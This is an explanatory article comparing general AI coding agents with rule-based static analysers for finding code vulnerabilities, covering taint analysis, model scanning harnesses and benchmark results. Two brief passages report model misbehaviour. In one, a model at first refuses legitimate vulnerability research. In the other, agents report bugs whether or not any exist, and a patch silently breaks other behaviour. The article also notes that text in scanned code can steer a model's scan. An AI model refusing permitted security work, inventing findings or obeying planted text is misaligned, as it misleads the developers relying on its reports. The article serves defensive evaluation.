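# Can general AI models replace specialised cybersecurity products?

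## What security products do, and how a language model scans code

Organisations buy cybersecurity products, which can be programs or services, to find vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker can use) in their computer systems, or to detect and stop attacks. For decades, human reviewers and dedicated tools did the work of finding vulnerabilities in source code. Large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code, can now do some of this work too. Claude and GPT are general models, which their makers built and sell for many uses. A specialised product is software or a service that a company sells for one security job, whether or not it contains a language model. How far a general model can replace a specialised product depends largely on what the product does.

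### Products by job

Some products search a program for flaws that nobody has reported yet. Static analysis, or SAST (static application security testing), checks the source code against fixed rules without running the program. Dynamic testing sends attack-like requests to a running web application and examines the replies, without access to the code. A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs and watches for crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes security researchers feeding millions of random video files to FFmpeg, a library that decodes video. The methods only partly overlap. Static analysis reaches code that rarely runs but has to approximate how that code behaves. Dynamic testing observes real behaviour, but only on the pages it reaches, and fuzzing works best when a mistake causes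 a crash.

Other products look up flaws that are already public. Each publicly registered vulnerability has an identifier called a CVE number. Software composition analysis (SCA) lists the third-party components inside a program, with their versions, and checks them against records of known flaws. A network vulnerability scanner connects to servers and other devices, identifies the software they run, and reports missing patches and risky settings. These products depend most on a complete inventory and a current database.

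Another group of products monitors or blocks activity on live systems. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products run on laptops and servers and look for an intruder's behaviour. Network products inspect and filter traffic. Identity products control who may log in and with what rights, and log products collect event records for analysts to search for traces of an attack. All of these products work on events that happen after the code has shipped, which cannot be observed by reading the source code.

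CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a briefing from the Washington think tank, uses roughly this division to judge which companies face competition from Claude Code Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, released in February 2026. The briefing treats static analysis and related kinds of code scanning, including SCA, as exposed, and it names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck among the exposed companies. It considers endpoint, network, identity and cloud-configuration products largely unaffected, although investors sold shares in several of their makers within days of the release. SCA is a poor fit for the exposed group because it is mainly a lookup, and a model that reads code well does not necessarily have an up-to-date list of CVEs.

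### Taint analysis on a small web page

Static analysis is the security product that competes most directly with a model that reads code. Its crudest form is a text search. Searching a codebase for the word "request" finds the places where the program accepts input from visitors, but also every comment that contains the word. The early security scanners ITS4 and Flawfinder ignored comments and matched function names against a list of dangerous ones, but they still flagged every use of a dangerous function, safe or not.

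Taint analysis narrows this down by following untrusted input through the program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023), a tutorial for the company's own static analyser, builds up the method from an example much like this one, in which a web page looks up a customer by name:

```python
name = request.GET.get("name")
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
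cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line takes whatever the visitor put into the web address. The second pastes it into a query in SQL, the language databases use, and the third sends the query to the database. If the visitor types `Smith`, the database returns Smith's record. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor instead types something like `' OR '1'='1`, which closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's record.

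An analyser starts from a list of sources, the places where outside data enters. `request.GET.get` is on the list, so the tool marks `name` as tainted. The next line builds a new string from `name`. Ordinary data flow analysis would stop tracking the data here, because it follows only values that stay the same. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`, where ordinary analysis highlights `x` and drops `y`, while taint tracking keeps `y` because it derives from `x`. By that rule, `query` is tainted too. The last line passes `query` to `cursor.execute`, which is on a list of sinks, the operations where hostile data can do harm. The tool now has a path from source to sink and reports it as a finding, the general term for a report of a suspected flaw that no one has yet confirmed.

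The tool also has a list of sanitizers, which are functions that make data harmless. If the developer had passed `name` through an escaping function on that list, the tool would have dropped the path. Much of the error in taint analysis comes from this list. If a company has written its own cleaning function, for example, the tool raises a false alarm until somebody adds the function to the rules.

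The opposite error, missing a real vulnerability, is harder to fix. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes an application that checks a redirect address against a list of permitted patterns, decodes it, and then sends the visitor there. Decoding changes the text, so an address that passed the check may mean something else by the time the browser follows it. A static analyser can detect the check without establishing whether it works. OpenAI cites a real case in Express, a widely used web framework (CVE-2024-29041). The weakness is real, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in emphasising it because it sells a model-based scanner.

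Products differ in how far they follow data through a program. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. Bandit parses a Python program into a tree of its grammatical parts and runs checks over the tree. Semgrep applies rules that resemble the code they match. CodeQL loads the code into a database and tracks taint across functions. Semgrep can also track taint, but only its Pro edition does so across functions and files, and its developer recommends at least 8 gigabytes of memory per processor core for cross-file tracking. No tool can compute every path because, as GitHub's documentation explains, the source of library functions may be unavailable and the targets of some calls are determined only when the program runs.

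### An IDOR, where no rule matches

Now take a page that shows a customer an invoice:

```python
@login_required
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = %s", [invoice_id])
    return invoice_page(cursor.fetchone())
```

The visitor has to log in, and SQL injection fails because the database receives the invoice number separately from the text of the query. But a customer whose invoice is at an address ending in 1041 can change the number to 1042 and read someone else's invoice. The fix is a short addition to the query, requiring that the invoice belong to the logged-in user.

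This flaw is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a missing check that lets one user reach another user's data by changing an identifier. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weakness types, illustrates it with a similar invoice query. Every line of the function does what its author intended, and a rule that looks for hostile data reaching a dangerous operation won't detect the missing check.

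Whether a function needs an access check can depend on facts outside the code. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) compares two functions that fetch a user by number in the same way. One returns the whole record, including the home address and passport number. The other returns only a username and an email address, so it is safe if the site treats those two fields as public. The paper also shows a half-repaired case, in which the code confirms that an invoice belongs to a given organisation but not that the visitor belongs to it. This gap is easy to miss in a quick read because a check is present. A check may also be in a parent class or in a configuration file that guards a whole group of pages, so a function can look unprotected when it isn't.

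Sources disagree about how well static analysis finds missing authorization checks. Lunghi and colleagues write that pattern-based rules cannot detect them. MITRE rates automated static analysis "High" in effectiveness for CWE-639, and adds that it can find "some instances" of the weakness. The MITRE text describes source-to-sink tracking in general terms and never mentions ownership checks, so the rating is weak evidence that static analysis can find missing ones. Semgrep takes a middle position. It says a team that knows what an ownership check looks like in its own application can write a rule that flags functions without one. This works, but each application needs its own rule. A language model is attractive because it might infer what the check should be from names, comments and neighbouring functions.

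### The steps of a model scan

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. To scan a codebase, it has to run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, and the surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the command and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The harness also determines what the model sees and in what order, which tools it can use, and how its output is checked. A general model in such a loop, with tools to read files, run commands and write code, is called a coding agent. Well-known examples are Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

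Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic describe a fairly simple harness. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an elaborate one, which the company ran on more than fifty of its own code repositories with Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners. Anthropic and OpenAI have also documented the scanners they sell, Claude Security and Codex Security. All three companies have a commercial interest (Cloudflare sells website protection), but their accounts agree on most of the steps.

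**Choosing files.** A large codebase holds far more text than a model can usefully consider at once. Carlini and colleagues have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5. Separate copies of the agent then each examine one file, starting with the highest-rated. Cloudflare begins with an agent that reads the whole repository and describes its entry points and trust boundaries, the places where data passes from less trusted to more trusted parts of a system. The harness turns this description into a queue of narrow tasks, each pairing a kind of attack with a part of the code. Codex Security produces a similar description, called a threat model, which the user can read and correct.

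**Forming a hypothesis.** The instruction can be very short. Carlini and colleagues say theirs is essentially "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The agent reads the file and suggests a possible flaw, for instance that `show_invoice` never checks whether the visitor owns the invoice. Cloudflare found that broad instructions made the model's search unfocused. It got better results by asking about one kind of flaw in one function, with the architecture description attached.

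**Tracing code.** The agent next checks its suspicion against the rest of the program. For the invoice page, it would open the file that defines `invoice_page`, look for a parent class or configuration that restricts access, and search for other functions that load invoices. Unlike a taint analyser, which computes paths over a graph of the program, the model chooses which paths to read. Cloudflare's harness does one form of this check as a separate stage. When it confirms a flaw in a shared library, it starts another agent for every repository that uses the library, to decide whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage, since a bug that nobody can reach is seldom urgent.

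The model may use conventional tools during a scan. OpenAI says in its post on SAST that Codex Security writes small fuzzers for isolated slices of code and uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions. OpenAI's help page for the product, *Codex Security*, says that it does not rely on fuzzing. The two statements are compatible if fuzzers are an optional tool for the model, but they show how hard it is to separate a model from conventional tools once it can run programs.

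**Self-checking.** Carlini and colleagues pass each finished report to a fresh agent and ask whether the bug is real and interesting, which filters out trivial bugs as well as false ones. Cloudflare's checking agent uses a different prompt, tries to disprove the original claim, and cannot submit findings of its own. The company reports that this removed much more noise than telling a single agent to be careful.

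**Building a reproducer.** A reproducer is an input or script that shows a reported flaw exists by triggering it. Carlini and colleagues' agent runs the actual program to test suspected flaws before the final check, and includes reproduction steps in its bug report. For a memory error in C code, the result is clear because a tool such as AddressSanitizer detects the illegal memory access. An IDOR is harder to confirm. Somebody must start the application, create two accounts and fetch one user's invoice as the other, and even a successful fetch proves a flaw only if the data was meant to be private. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, when Codex Security fails to reproduce a finding, it keeps the finding in the report as unvalidated, with a log of what it tried.

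The model then estimates how severe the flaw is. Anthropic hired human contractors to review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%, which suggests that the model rates bugs in open-source code well. Inside a company, severity also depends on who can reach the service and what data it holds, which the code often does not show. Anthropic therefore asks users of Claude Security to describe how they deploy the code and which risks they have accepted, and the scanner uses the answers when deciding what to flag. However, Anthropic warns in the documentation for its Claude Code plugin that a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability.

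**Proposing a patch.** In that plugin, one agent drafts the change in a scratch copy of the repository and another reviews it. The reviewing agent must confirm that the patch fixes the finding, introduces no new vulnerability and doesn't otherwise change the program's behaviour. If it can't, the user gets a note instead of a patch. A person decides whether to apply the change. Cloudflare's experience suggests this matters, because a few of the patches it let the model write fixed the original bug but silently broke something else.

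### Where chance and limited attention enter

A rule-based scanner gives the same findings each time it runs the same rules on the same code. A language model picks its words partly at random, and a small difference early on can lead the agent to a different file. Anthropic says that two scans of the same code can produce different findings, and advises users to scan regularly. Tenable sells vulnerability scanners, and its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports variation of up to 30% between runs in the number of findings and in severity rankings.

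What a single scan finds therefore depends heavily on chance. Carlini and colleagues ran their harness a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, for a total of under $20,000. One run, costing less than $50, found a 27-year-old bug. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the real cost of finding the bug is closer to $20,000, though the other runs also produced several dozen findings. Repeating a scan makes a miss less likely but cannot rule it out. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of catching a given flaw, and the runs are independent, ten runs will still miss it about 35% of the time.

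A model scan is also limited by the context window, the amount of text the model can work on at once. When the window fills up, the harness has to compress the earlier text, which may discard earlier findings. Cloudflare estimates that before this happens, a single agent session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places worth examining. The company also noticed that its agents drifted towards the kinds of attack that had already worked. Its harness counters this by having agents flag the areas they only skimmed and putting those areas back in the queue. Anthropic's plugin ends its report with a statement of what it did and did not examine. Without such a statement, an empty result is little evidence that the code is clean, because the agents may never have opened it.

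The text being scanned can also interfere with a language model's scan. Anthropic warns that anyone who can add text or code to a proposed change can steer the plugin's automated scan of it. Comments in the source cannot steer a taint analyser, because it discards them before it starts. Refusals also make a model's results vary. Mythos Preview at first refused to do vulnerability research on one of Cloudflare's projects, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, even though the code was unchanged.

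### Precision, recall and F1

Cloudflare says that a model told to find bugs will report bugs whether or not the code has any. Any comparison of scanners therefore needs to measure at least false alarms and missed bugs.

Suppose a program contains 20 real flaws. A scan reports 30 findings, and triage, the work of checking which findings are real, how serious they are and which come first, confirms 12 of them. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real: 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the scan reported, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. F1 combines the two in a single score that is high only when both are high:

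F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.48

A more cautious scanner might report 5 findings, all real. Its precision is 100%, its recall 25% and its F1 0.40. A team with one part-time reviewer could still reasonably prefer it, because F1 gives equal weight to time wasted on false alarms and to missed flaws, which few organisations would do.

A person can measure a tool's precision by checking its reports, but measuring recall requires a list of every real flaw, which doesn't exist for working software. Experimenters instead plant flaws, use old versions of programs whose flaws later became public, or label a sample by hand. Semgrep, for example, used 275 hand-reviewed IDOR labels in one comparison. A recall figure is therefore the share of these known flaws that the tool found, not the share of all flaws in the software.

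In statistics, "true positive rate" is another name for recall, but several security sources use it for precision. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* gives Claude Code a true positive rate of 22% on IDORs because 13 of its 59 reported findings were correct. This is precision, since the divisor is the number of reports, and it doesn't show how many IDORs the agent missed. Readers can usually recognise this usage when a "false positive rate" is also given and the two rates add up to 100%, as with the 18% true positive rate and 82% false positive rate in Semgrep's article. The rates always add up to 100% when both are shares of the reports, but under the standard definitions they would do so only by coincidence.

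### What "replace" can mean

The claim that models will replace security products runs together questions about a tool, a product category and a vendor.

Whether a model can replace a particular tool depends on the organisation using it. A company considering cancelling its static analyser's licence and scanning with Claude or GPT instead needs to know whether it would lose anything it relies on. That depends in part on the model's precision and recall on the company's own code, and on repeatability, which Tenable considers essential for enterprises with strict compliance requirements. Anthropic tells users to run its plugin alongside static analysis, dependency scanning and code review, and OpenAI states in its FAQ that Codex Security does not replace static analysis. Their caution carries some weight because both companies would gain from claiming more, though modest claims also protect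 them from blame for what a scan misses.

To replace static analysis (SAST) as a category, a model would have to do every job buyers now use it for, including the routine ones. OpenAI's list of what SAST does well includes enforcing coding standards and catching known patterns at scale with predictable trade-offs. A model could beat static analysers at finding IDORs and still do none of these jobs. Success in one category is also weak evidence of success in another, since a model that reads source code well may not be able to monitor ten thousand laptops.

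A vendor can change what it sells, so it may survive the decline of its original technique by building a harness around another company's model. Semgrep, for example, became known for rule-based analysis and now offers Semgrep Multimodal, which it tests against Anthropic's and OpenAI's scanners. The AI laboratories, which started with general models, now offer specialised security products. Claude Security and Codex Security each combine a general model with prompts, checking agents and reports for a single security job. A company that replaces its static analyser with one of them has changed tool and vendor, but it has still bought a specialised product.

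## Experiments comparing models with rule-based code scanners

How much a team would lose by giving up its static analyser depends on how much the analyser finds. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 static security analysers described in research papers up to the end of 2024. Most of these tools look for a small set of well-known weaknesses, mainly injection flaws and memory errors, and the flaws they detect are rarely exploitable. Their developers usually tested them on small collections of programs they had assembled themselves, so the published accuracy figures are a weak guide to the tools' accuracy on other code.

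### How much CodeQL and Semgrep find

The widely used scanners CodeQL and Semgrep also miss many vulnerabilities. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) tested them on 1,080 short programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed to provoke one weakness. A reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second reviewer, who independently checked a tenth of them, almost always agreed. About 39% of the programs were vulnerable. CodeQL caught 34% of these, with a precision of 67%, and Semgrep caught 54%, with a precision of 52%.

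Nearly half of Semgrep's alerts were wrong, and it missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs. These errors almost cancelled out in the totals, so Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure and the human reviewers 61%. Counting only the alerts on which both tools agreed raised precision to 76% but cut recall to 30%.

Short programs written by a language model differ considerably from a company's codebase. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the scanners on real flaws in OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate its user's own computer. They collected 446 public advisories about flaws that OpenClaw's developers had fixed, and ran the scanners on the affected files as they stood before each fix. On the 217 most recent flaws, Semgrep's paid edition had a recall of 21.7%, CodeQL had 13.8%, and the two together had 31.3%. The scoring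 was lenient, because any alert in a file that the fix later changed counted as a hit, whatever the alert was about.

Much of the problem was that the standard rules describe ordinary web applications, while OpenClaw does unusual things such as building prompts and loading plug-in skills. Zhang and colleagues used the older advisories to write 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries for this one program. These raised recall on the newer flaws to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL. CodeQL also found 15 of 18 missing authorization checks, up from none. Some of those 18 were in the advisories used to write the rules, but the result still supports Semgrep's claim that a team can write rules for the access checks in its own application.

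The new rules also produced many false alarms. On the version of OpenClaw current in June 2026, which has more than 16,000 files, each tool produced around 3,500 alerts with the added rules. Only 3 of the 25 alerts checked from each tool were real. An alert counted as real if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, even if no working attack was shown. Many rules relied on a variable's name to determine whether an attacker could control it, which often gave the wrong result. Others missed a safety check because the developers had moved it into a separate helper file.

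Some flaws had no pattern for the rules to match. For example, if a list of forbidden addresses lacks an entry, the code looks like correct code, and only someone who knows what the list should contain can see the mistake. The custom rules found at most half of these flaws.

### Semgrep's 2025 test of Claude Code and Codex

Early coding agents also produced many false positives. In 2025 Semgrep ran Claude Code (with the model Sonnet 4) and Codex (with o4-mini) on 11 open-source Python web applications, totalling over 800,000 lines. It asked the agents to look for one kind of flaw at a time, and its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code found 46 real flaws (14% of its findings) and Codex found 21 (18%). Both models are long out of date, so these results are mainly useful as a baseline for later ones.

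| Kind of flaw | Claude Code: correct reports | Codex: correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| Server-side request forgery (making the server send requests chosen by the attacker) | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Cross-site scripting (running the attacker's script in another visitor's browser) | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
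| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |

Claude Code's reports of IDORs were correct far more often than its reports of SQL injection, which taint analysers handle best. Finding injection flaws required following a value across functions and files, and Semgrep observed that Claude Code lost track of values when data passed from the server to the browser, confused fixed values with visitor input, and overlooked sanitizers.

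An IDOR can be visible in a single function, like the one Claude Code found in Indico, an open-source event-management system (CVE-2025-59034). The function receives the logged-in visitor in a variable called `user`, then overwrites that variable with the account the visitor has asked to see. The permission check that follows therefore tests whether the account may modify itself, which is always true.

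Semgrep later sorted the 59 IDOR reports by where the application kept its access checks. Where there was no check, 11 of 16 reports were correct, and where the whole check was in one function or file, 3 of 6 were. Where the check was spread over several files, or a framework applied it automatically, all 37 reports were wrong. (This breakdown adds up to 14 correct reports, one more than Semgrep's headline figure.) As with injection, the agent reasoned well over a few lines of code and badly across files, but IDORs more often fit into a few lines.

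The advantage on IDORs was also specific to Claude Code. None of Codex's five IDOR reports was correct. When Semgrep tried a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5-Codex, only 2 of its 44 IDOR reports were correct.

Semgrep may have increased the agents' false positives by telling them in the prompt that people had already reported several flaws of the requested kind, which encourages a model to invent some. A bigger limitation for the question of replacement is that the study has no results for a rule-based scanner on the same applications. It also has no recall figure.

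### Agents and analysers on the same applications

Several companies ran direct comparisons in 2026. The most detailed is reported in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Tal, Liu and their colleagues all work for Snyk, which sells the static analyser Snyk Code. They used 20 open-source web applications with 108 known flaws, 62 of which span more than one file. A finding counted only if it named the right kind of flaw and, in most cases, located both the source and the sink to within two lines.

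Snyk Code found 89 of the 108 flaws, and Claude Code with the model Opus 5 found 85. Snyk Code found 16 flaws that Claude Code missed, and Claude Code found 12 that Snyk Code missed. If the tools were equally good, a split of those 28 flaws at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time (p = 0.57), so the test does not show that either is better. Together they found 101 flaws, and five other configurations found no others.

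Flaws that cross files were largely no longer a problem. Claude Code found 53 of the 62, and Snyk Code found 49. Snyk Code led on flaws within a single file, 40 to 32, mostly because the instructions built into Claude Code's review command exclude or restrict three kinds of flaw. Changing the prompt was enough to change which tool came out ahead. In a later run on 19 of the applications with a different prompt, the same model found 93 of 105 flaws and Snyk Code found 87.

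Both tools missed most of the five cross-site scripting flaws in which data passes from the server to the browser. Snyk Code found none and Claude Code found two. Of three authorization flaws, Snyk Code again found none, while the Claude Code configurations found two or three. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the difference is in the same direction as in Zhang and colleagues' results with standard rules.

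The two tools differed more in how much they reported. Claude Code made 114 reports, 75% of which matched a known flaw, while Snyk Code made 425, 21% of which matched one. Most of Snyk Code's unmatched reports were about issues the test did not score, mainly passwords and keys written into the code, and some may be real problems. Counting only the kinds of flaw the test scored, 81% of Claude Code's reports and 69% of Snyk Code's matched a known flaw. Snyk Code took 8 minutes to scan all 20 applications, while the comparable AI scanners took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours.

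The AI scanners also reported at least seven real flaws that were missing from both the authors' list and Snyk Code's results. The authors reproduced all seven on running applications. In six of them, the data passes through a third-party library, and taint analysers often have no model of what such a library does with data. After Snyk updated a rule for one of the seven, a new scan found that flaw but none of the other six.

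In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5.5, found 73.8% of the target flaws when it reviewed 260 code changes directly. It also reported at least one problem in 85% of the corrected versions. Some of these reports may describe other real flaws, because the test checked for only one flaw per change, but a developer would have to read them either way.

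Rule-based tools did much worse in a test by staff at another vendor, Kolega.Dev, which sells a scanner that combines a language model with its own analysis. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared 15 scanners on 26 Python applications containing 676 flaws and 120 pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model on the test's main score, had a recall of 50% and a precision of 79%. Semgrep's recall was 17.5%, Snyk's 17% and SonarQube's 6.5%. On SQL injection, the general models found 95% of the flaws and the rule-based tools 32%. *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* (Hasan) reports a later round with newer models, in which GPT-5.5 had a recall of 58% and Claude Opus 4.8 had 52%, while the rule-based tools' results were almost unchanged.

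Snyk's analyser therefore found 82% of the flaws in Snyk's test and 17% in Kolega.Dev's. Several differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has separated them:

- **The choice of flaws.** Snyk's staff wrote out a path from source to sink for each flaw on their list, a format that suits what a taint analyser can find. Kolega.Dev's list covers 18 families of weakness. It counts a missing login as a flaw even where the author of a teaching application left it out on purpose.
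- **The size of the code.** Kolega.Dev's applications average under 800 lines, so an agent can simply read everything. Semgrep's 2025 applications averaged more than 70,000.
- **What the models had seen before.** Kolega.Dev used public teaching applications, and the models may have learned about their flaws in training. Snyk's flaws were all deliberate too. Some came with demonstration applications, and the authors planted the rest with the help of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which may make them easier for related models to recognise.

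Kolega.Dev's own scanner came first in its test, with a recall of 81% and a precision of 39%. Pellew and Raza ranked the results by F3, a score that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Under F1, which weights the two equally, their scanner drops to sixth place and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads.

Results on real flaws in real repositories look much worse for every tool. The security vendor Trent ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7), Codex (with GPT-5.3), Semgrep, CodeQL and its own agent three times each on 28 flaws from CWE-Bench, a set of publicly registered vulnerabilities with their fixes. According to a summary on the website Clawdbytes, Claude Code reported the right kind of flaw somewhere in the repository 65% of the time, Trent's agent 64% and Semgrep about 43%. When the report also had to identify the file that the developers later patched, Trent's agent scored 25%, Claude Code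 8.7%, Semgrep and CodeQL about 3.6% each (one flaw in 28), and Codex 1.8%.

The stricter measure is more useful, because under the looser one a scanner that reports cross-site scripting somewhere in a large web application gets credit even if its report has nothing to do with the known flaw. But the strict measure can be harsh: Claude Code got no credit for a flaw in the wiki software XWiki because it examined the right file but gave the flaw the wrong name. A similar effect appears in Snyk's test, where OpenAI's Codex Security, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found the right file for 80 flaws but the right lines for only 34. *VulnGym* (2026), a newer set of test repositories, marks the entry point, the dangerous operation and the path between them for every flaw, so testers can see at which step an agent failed.

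Clawdbytes's figures need some caution. Three runs on 28 flaws make 84 attempts, but neither 8.7% nor 1.8% of 84 is a whole number, so Trent must have left some attempts out or weighted them. The summary also gives the gap between 25% and 1.8% as 22-fold, when it is about 14-fold.

DeepSource, which sells automated code review, published a fourth comparison, on 165 real flaws. It reports F1 scores instead of recall.

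| Test, and the company behind it | Measure | Best general model | Best rule-based scanner | The company's own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tal and colleagues (Snyk) | Recall, 108 planted flaws | Claude Code with Opus 5: 79% | Snyk Code: 82% | Snyk Code: 82% |
| Pellew and Raza (Kolega.Dev) | Recall, 676 flaws in teaching applications | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 50% | Semgrep: 17.5% | 81% |
| Clawdbytes (on Trent's test) | Right kind of flaw and right file, 28 real flaws | Claude Code with Opus 4.7: 8.7% | Semgrep and CodeQL: 3.6% | 25% |
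| DeepSource | F1, 165 real flaws | Codex: 77.7% | Semgrep, free edition: 36.7% | 84.5% |

In all four tests, the company's own product came first on the measure that the company emphasised. Comparing products that the tester does not sell is safer. In the three tests by companies without a purely rule-based scanner, the best general model beat the best rule-based tool by a factor of two or more. These companies sell the alternative to rule-based tools, so they gain from making those tools look weak. But a rule-based scanner kept up with a current agent only in the test by the scanner's own maker.

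### Isolated snippets and laptop models

Some studies have results that look decisive but designs that cannot settle whether models can replace scanners. *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* (Kaushik, Bhardwaj and colleagues, September 2026) tested models and two static analysers, Bearer and NodeJSScan, on 125 isolated snippets of JavaScript. Bearer identified none of the flaws and NodeJSScan identified one. GPT-4o mini named the right weakness in 34% of the snippets. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 29%, and in 60% after extra training on 1,000 labelled examples.

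Testing on snippets removes the surrounding code that a static analyser needs. Suppose the test contained only the last line of the earlier SQL injection example, `cursor.execute(query)`. A taint analyser would find a sink but no source, so it would have no path to report. A model can still guess from the code's appearance whether it is vulnerable. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their setting favours models for this reason.

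The models' scores are also less impressive than they seem. Each snippet contained exactly one of five weaknesses, and each weakness appeared equally often, so random guessing would have scored 20%. None of the snippets was safe, so this part of the study could not measure how often the models flag safe code. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how well current models perform.

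Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, using a design that favours the scanner rather than the models. They ran an agent with three open models on a gaming laptop, compared its findings with those of Bandit, the rule-based scanner for Python, and concluded that such an agent is not yet suitable for the job. The result is relevant to teams that cannot send their code to an outside company, but models small enough to run on a laptop are much weaker than the ones behind Claude Code or Codex. Using Bandit's output as the standard is also a problem, because the agent gets no credit for real flaws that Bandit misses.

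### Models that write rules or filter alerts

A team can use a model and a static analyser together. Zhang and colleagues needed expert work to write their custom rules for OpenClaw, and they suggest that a model could draft such rules from an advisory and its fix. These would be ordinary rules that give the same answer every time and cost almost nothing to run.

*ARQ* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that improves existing CodeQL queries in this way. One query looks for double frees, errors in which a C program releases the same memory twice. The original query connected two releases only if they were in the same branch of an `if` statement, so it missed double frees where the releases were in separate `if` statements that could both run.

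The model writes two small, almost identical programs that should expose a weakness in the CodeQL query. The system runs them with a memory checker, which detects whether the error really occurs, and compares the outcome with CodeQL's result. If the results differ, the model edits the query. The system accepts the edit only if the new query gives the right answer on every test program so far, which keeps one repair from undoing another.

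Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 official queries for C and C++. In the best case, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, correct detections on one collection of test programs rose from 7,009 to 15,406, while precision stayed above 98%. But on another collection, the queries edited by GPT-5.4 found slightly fewer flaws than the originals. Both collections consist of artificial programs, and precision could be much lower on live code, as it was with the custom OpenClaw rules. There is some evidence from real software, since the improved queries found a bug in the compression library zlib that a developer confirmed.

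Using a model to filter a scanner's alerts can reduce false alarms, but the model can also discard real flaws. In one part of Snyk's test, Claude Code had to run Snyk Code and received its findings before writing its own report. Claude Code reported 97 findings, of which 80 matched known flaws. Snyk Code had reported 425 findings and found 89 of the known flaws, so Claude Code must have dropped at least nine that it had been given. Its built-in restrictions probably account for some of these. Receiving Snyk Code's findings did not improve Claude Code's average recall, which was 75% with them and 76% without them at the same effort setting. Running the two tools separately and merging their reports found more flaws (101), but left 539 findings to check.

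Filters are hard to test fairly because someone has to know which alerts are false. *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, uses publicly registered vulnerabilities as the real alerts and other output from static analysers as "approximate false positives". If some of those are real flaws, an agent loses points for correctly keeping them. Analysers can also be used to direct a model to the parts of the code it should examine, as in the product that Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* tests and in open-source tools such as raptor, which Semgrep's *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* lists.

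A more cautious hybrid leaves all detection to the analyser and has the model explain each alert to the developer. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of such a tool in a study of 24 participants. In the newer version, the model had to read the surrounding code and the triggered rule before answering. Participants found this version easier to use, and their odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times higher. The study found no difference in how accurately they told real alerts from false ones, though it was too small to rule one out. In interviews, participants said they wanted the tool to find and explain flaws, but wanted to make the judgement and apply the fix themselves.

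## Experiments giving the same model different surrounding software

Most of the products compared so far differed in both model and harness, so the results cannot show which one caused the differences in performance. Buyers need to know which, because Semgrep Multimodal, Claude Security and Codex Security all run general models that customers can also use directly. If the same model finds as many flaws with only a good prompt, the product adds little to detection.

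Semgrep quotes Clint Gibler, OpenAI's cyber lead, as saying that AI laboratories tell customers "all you need is the model", while security vendors answer that "it's all the scaffolding", another word for the harness. Gibler thinks that the model, the prompt, the harness and the budget all matter. Experiments can test this by changing one of them and holding the others fixed.

### Giving the model a list of places to check

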